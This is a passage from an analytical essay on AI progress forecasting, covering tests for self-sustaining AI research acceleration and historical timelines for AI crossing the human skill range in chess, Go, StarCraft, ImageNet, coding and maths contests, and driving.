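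*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a test that a company could run. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported is accurate, productivity rose by about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

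In Anthropic's October survey, staff reported being twice as productive as a few months earlier, which would put the company close to the threshold. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, doubling every four months means productivity rises about 15% with each point. But a staff survey is weak evidence about research output. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

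Diminishing returns are clearer when AI works without supervision. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot quickly picks everything within reach, and spending more on it then achieves little until a better model is available.

METR has tried to measure what each further gain costs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that a further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR stresses that its estimate for people is very uncertain. It also let six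 AI models start from an already highly optimised version and spend up to $10,000, but they have made only small contributions so far.

### Is more ability still worth having near the top?

Differences between human experts are the best evidence on whether extra ability still improves results. If the best people in a field achieve far more than those who are merely very good, a system that matches the second group can still gain from improving. It has little to gain if the two groups achieve about the same.

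Greenblatt applies this to AI research in his Redwood Research post. In a field of 2 million people, he puts the median researcher at an AI company about 1.5 SDs above the field's median and the best few at about 4.5. He thinks the best are much better than the median at getting results from a given amount of compute, so returns shouldn't diminish as soon as AI reaches their level.

To measure this, we would compare output at equally spaced levels of ability. Suppose that people at 1.5, 3 and 4.5 SDs produce 1, 3 and 9 useful results a year. Output triples at each step, which gives no reason to expect the next 1.5 SDs to be worth less. If they instead produce 1, 3 and 3.5, returns are already falling within the human range. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The best-known researchers also have better colleagues and more equipment, and some were lucky, so the spread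 in results probably overstates the effect of ability alone.

Even good figures would only cover the range of human ability. Greenblatt discusses AI that is about 6 SDs beyond the best person, which is further than the best person is from the median. He accepts that returns could fall sharply just past the human range, with no sign of this within it. Some tasks have an obvious limit. Perfect play at noughts and crosses can't be improved, and a doctor can't get more information from a blood test than the sample contains. In research, the limit may be the time an experiment takes. But Greenblatt notes that an AI that gains little from extra ability in one field may reach the same goal through another.

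Later gains can also be worth more than earlier ones. Ord points out that revenue may rise faster than technical quality, and Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, since employers pay people for their time. If an AI's value is proportional to the length of task it can finish, each doubling of that length adds twice as much value as the one before. An employer who can't use a system below 99% reliability would see no benefit for many steps, then a large benefit once it reached that threshold.

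### Putting the effects into the count

A higher required success rate means more doublings. The working-week estimate was 7.2 doublings from sixteen minutes at 80% success, or 29 months at four months per doubling. Requiring 99% success adds 4.5 doublings under the half-life model, 5.4 under METR's curve and 7.5 under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, or 18 to 30 more months. If the AI would also cost ten times as much as a person at first, its price would take another 12 to 17 months to fall to the same level.

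Harder research makes each step take longer. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the 7.2 doublings take 39 months instead of 29. However, the four-month figure comes from years in which research was already getting harder and companies were spending more to compensate. A forecaster therefore has reason to lengthen the steps only if they expect spending to grow more slowly than it did in those years, or research to get harder faster.

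If later steps are worth less, the date when AI reaches a given ability doesn't change, so the lower value belongs in the estimate of what that ability is worth. It does affect the number of steps when the target is itself a benefit, such as a tenfold increase in a laboratory's output. Reaching that target takes six steps if each raises output by 50%, but eight if the first raises it by 50% and each later percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the one before.

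## How long AI took to pass through the human range in earlier cases

A forecaster can check an estimate of the remaining steps against fields where AI has already gone from ordinary human ability to the best. These cases also test an old claim that the gap between an average person and the best is tiny on the scale of AI progress. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that the size of this gap matters because a wider one gives people more time between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to endanger them.

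### Is the human range narrow?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, drew a line marked with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein, with the last two almost touching. He argued that all human brains have the same parts, so the cleverest and least clever people differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, but many readers took the diagram as a forecast of speed. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives an example of such a forecast. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

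Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that AI won't necessarily cross the human range quickly just because human brains have similar designs. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow one with a broken fuel tank takes an afternoon to fix, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Someone who builds a car from scratch and matches the slowest one in the yard can't make it as fast as the others with such a simple repair. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, AI developers are like the person building from scratch.

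The human range looks wide when measured by results. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data on games, where programs took decades to get from mediocre to brilliant. He considers four explanations:

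- Mutations make some people much worse at a task than the shared design allows. He thinks this still leaves it unexplained why the distance from a mouse to an average person isn't far greater than the distance from there to Einstein.
- Brains evolved for other things, so people play chess in a roundabout way, like a child who builds a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game. But driving uses abilities that brains did evolve for, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.
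- AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and the average lands in the human range. He finds it surprising that this would happen so often.
- People are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among them are large. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500.

Alexander leans towards the fourth, without much confidence. One of his readers gave a good answer to the puzzle in the third, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets.

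Training probably explains much of the remaining width of the human range. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, reports that AI took about four decades to pass through the human range in chess and about two in backgammon. A reader replied that champions are both talented and highly trained, so we can learn little about the range of general intelligence from the width of the range in chess.

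Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated the distance. He adds that crossing the human range has so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

### Five crossings and their definitions

AI Impacts (2020) timed AI's progress through the human range in five tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating of 800, 1957 | Rating above the best human's, 2006 | 49 |
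| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Probably at least beginner level, about 1956 | Drew with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beat people who had just learned the game, 1998 | Beat a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Beat a trained person, 2015 | 3 |

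The end points differ a lot between cases. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games against Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) concludes only that the program was close to the best player's level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) describes the end point as high professional level, which is below the best human performance. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who had come about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa (2020) warns that the comparison also depends on whether AI is allowed to give commands faster than a person can. The crossing starts in StarCraft and ends in its sequel, StarCraft II.

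ImageNet has the least reliable human benchmarks. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained level comes from five people, drawn from the researchers and their friends, who picked the right label within five guesses for 74% to 89% of the pictures. The trained level comes from the better of two annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice, because few people would want to spend that long labeling pictures.

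*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. It sets the superhuman level at half that rate, which AI reached in 2017. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so small differences between error rates near 5% don't mean much. The three years are therefore the time AI took to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a practised one, and shouldn't count as the time it took to match the best human.

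### Chess

Chess has the longest record, though the early data are poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes an early rating of 800 from a book by Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to give a source for it.

| Year | Program | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | Mainframe |
| 1983 | Belle | 2250 (US rating) | Custom chess circuits |
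| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 4 MHz processor |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Beat a grandmaster in a tournament | Custom chess circuits |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion | 480 custom chess chips |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Ordinary computer |
| 2020 | Best program | 3558 | Ordinary computer |

AI Impacts ends the crossing in 2006 because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was stronger overall. Kasparov's rating was 2851 when the program Rybka reached 2902, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the end a year earlier, with the program Shredder 9. Both dates depend on treating ratings from computer lists as equal to human ratings.

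On inexpensive machines, the rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or 58 points a year. AI Impacts puts an average player at about 1500. At that pace, the time from average player to champion is:

(2882 − 1500) ÷ 58 ≈ 24 years

A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500, so the last 382 points to the best human rating would take about seven years. The machines with custom circuits took longer. Deep Thought first beat a grandmaster nine years before Deep Blue's match and 18 years before Rybka.

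Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain. Grace attributes 30 to 60 points to each doubling of computing power. If power doubled every two years, it doubled 11 times in the 22 years, which would account for 330 to 660 of the 1,271 points. Better programs presumably account for the rest. After passing the best people, programs gained another 656 points in 14 years, so they did not stall at the human champion's level.

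### Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the whole crossing at more than 30 years. Go still looks like the best example for Yudkowsky's view, and Alexander once cited it in support, because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol in six months.

Differences in Go strength can be conveniently measured in handicap stones, each roughly a free move for the weaker player at the start. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects public games between people and leading programs. It assumes that one amateur grade is worth one stone, that professional grades are a third of a stone apart, and that a handicap of n stones is worth only n − ½.

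At the end of 1997, the leading Go program, Handtalk, won two of three games against strong young players who gave it 11 stones. This puts it at about 6 kyu, a middling amateur grade 14 stones below the top professionals. In 2012, Zen beat a top-grade professional who gave it four stones, which puts it 3.5 stones below the top. Programs gained 10.5 stones in about 14 years, or 0.75 a year.

In March 2016, Zen beat another top-grade professional with a three-stone handicap, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with no handicap. That put AlphaGo about 2.5 stones ahead of Zen, or a little over three years of progress at the earlier pace. These figures are rough, since a single win only shows that a program was probably at least that strong, and Zen's opponents were past their best. But they suggest that AlphaGo's leap was smaller than the headlines implied. It seemed enormous partly because the top professional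 grades are so close together in strength.

Two changes of method mattered most for Go programs. Faster processors hardly helped them from about 2000 to 2006, but a new way of searching through possible moves, introduced in 2006, let them use many processors at once. Late in 2014, programmers began using neural networks to judge positions, and large companies started paying for the work. Programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores each, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its first professional match, in October 2015.

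The last stretch, from beating a low-ranked professional in October 2015 to beating the top-ranked player in May 2017, took 19 months. Experts expected this only once it had begun. After the first match became public, an expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about seven weeks later. AlphaGo Zero later climbed the last thousand places in the rankings in 25 hours of training, but by then its developers already had most of the method.

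### Mathematics and programming contests

General-purpose models have moved through the human range much faster. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was at about the 11th percentile on the programming site Codeforces and solved about 12% of the problems in the AIME mathematics contest. That September, by OpenAI's figures, o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile on Codeforces and solved 45% of the AIME problems. A typical AIME entrant solves about a third of the problems, so models passed the median in both contests within four months.

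| Contest | Median contestant | Highest level reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | o1-preview on Codeforces, September 2024 | Ahead of the best team at the student world finals, September 2025 | 12 |
| Mathematics | o1-preview on the AIME, September 2024 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 10 |

AI took longer to pass through the human range in programming if we count specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaCode matched the median Codeforces contestant in February 2022, and 43 months later OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals, where the best human team solved 11. Two months before the finals, however, a human programmer beat OpenAI's entry in a ten-hour contest on problems with no perfect solution, so when AI reaches the top of the human range depends on the contest.

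In mathematics, AI took 28 months to go from school problems to olympiad gold. GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of grade-school word problems in March 2023. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. About a tenth of contestants reached that threshold, and five had full marks. In the ten months to July 2025, AI went from the level of a typical AIME entrant to the top tenth of a much stronger group, but it didn't match the best contestants.

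The third case is the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's line for technical test questions. AI took 29 months to go from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert, which is also below the best human performance.

### Why the recent crossings were faster

Money explains much of the difference. Chess programs got about half a doubling of computing power a year. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings. The 24 years from average chess player to champion contain 12 doublings, and at the current pace those take:

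12 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 5.2 years

That is not far from the 43 months in programming. This is a rough comparison between the computing power a chess program uses during a game and the computing power developers use to train a model. But it suggests that the human range in programming contests may be about as wide as in chess, and that developers are crossing it with far larger budgets.

General methods also save time. A chess program's knowledge of openings was no use in Go, so each game needed its own specialists. When OpenAI trained models to reason at length, the models improved at both mathematics and programming. Language models also start by learning from what people have written about a subject, including worked solutions, which can bring them to an ordinary level quickly. If this explains much of their fast progress, we should expect them to improve more slowly near the top, since the best people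 write very little of the text. The contest results don't show this slowdown, perhaps because a program can check the answers and a model can learn from its own attempts.

These cases may still underestimate how long AI takes to cross the human range. We can time a crossing only after AI reaches the best human level, so any recent crossings on the list must be fast ones. If AI reached the median human level in ten fields in 2022, any of those fields where it has since reached the best human level took under five years, and the slower fields aren't on the list yet.

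*AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that AI took 18 years to go from above-average play to an unbeatable program in limit poker, a form of the game with fixed bets. AI Impacts cites an expert who thought that twenty years of work had brought robots less than 1% of the way to human level at grasping objects in general.

Contests also have clear rules and scores, and the task is already defined. Developers can run millions of practice games or problems and learn from every result.

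### Driving

Driving is the best-known case in which the final improvements took a long time. In 2007, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the Urban Challenge, a race through staged traffic, and several driverless cars completed it. Sixteen years later, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* described self-driving cars as still not ready for general use, although they had driven millions of miles without a driver.

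The essay's explanation is that developers could discover some problems only after solving earlier ones, so they couldn't list them all in advance. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and one that can't deal with rubbish won't cover enough miles to encounter a fire crew. Few people expected pranksters to disable cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or a car to drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete.

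By 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and it reported in its own studies that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This was about eighteen years after the Urban Challenge and about eight after Alexander placed the cars between the worst and best drivers. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and the human average includes people who are drunk or tired, so these results don't show that AI has matched a careful professional everywhere.

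The delay in driving may be longer than in other kinds of work. A car can kill someone, so it needs a far lower failure rate than a program that drafts reports for a person to check. Companies also had to build the vehicles and get permission to use them.

### A range for the last stretch

| Field | Start of the last stretch | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beat a grandmaster, 1988 | Beat the champion, 1997, or passed every human rating, 2006 | 9 to 18 years |
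| Limit poker | Beat a team of professionals, about 2007 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 8 years at most |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | Level of the weaker champions | Beat the best-known champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
| Go | Beat a professional, 2015 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | 19 months |
| Programming contests | 99.8th percentile (OpenAI's o3), December 2024 | Ahead of the best student team, September 2025 | 9 months |

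Poker's eight years are a maximum because they end with an unbeatable program, which is better than the best person. The median in the table is two to three years, but chess and poker come from a time of slower investment. At one doubling of computing power every two years, their last stretches contain 4 to 9 doublings, which would take 1.7 to 3.9 years at today's pace. After this adjustment, all five cases fall between nine months and four years.

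Estimates from other methods fit this range. The Lab's projection puts 30 months between the domain expert and the top performer, and Greenblatt's two models give 1.1 and 1.9 years from rank 1,000 to rank 1. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because all the estimates depend on developers continuing to increase computing power quickly. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips now do, the last stretch in chess would correspond to three to seven years.

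For open-ended work, nine months to four years is better used as a lower estimate, as programming shows. A year after AI beat the best student team in a programming contest, Naam put the 80% time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI at about sixteen minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the nature of this gap between clean and messy work is one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

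A forecaster who expects AI to progress on messy work as it did in contests can use the range as it stands. If they expect progress to resemble that in driving, they should allow at least eight years for AI to go from better than the worst people in the job to only better than the average. Anyone who takes the first view has to explain the sixteen minutes, and the second view is based on a single case.
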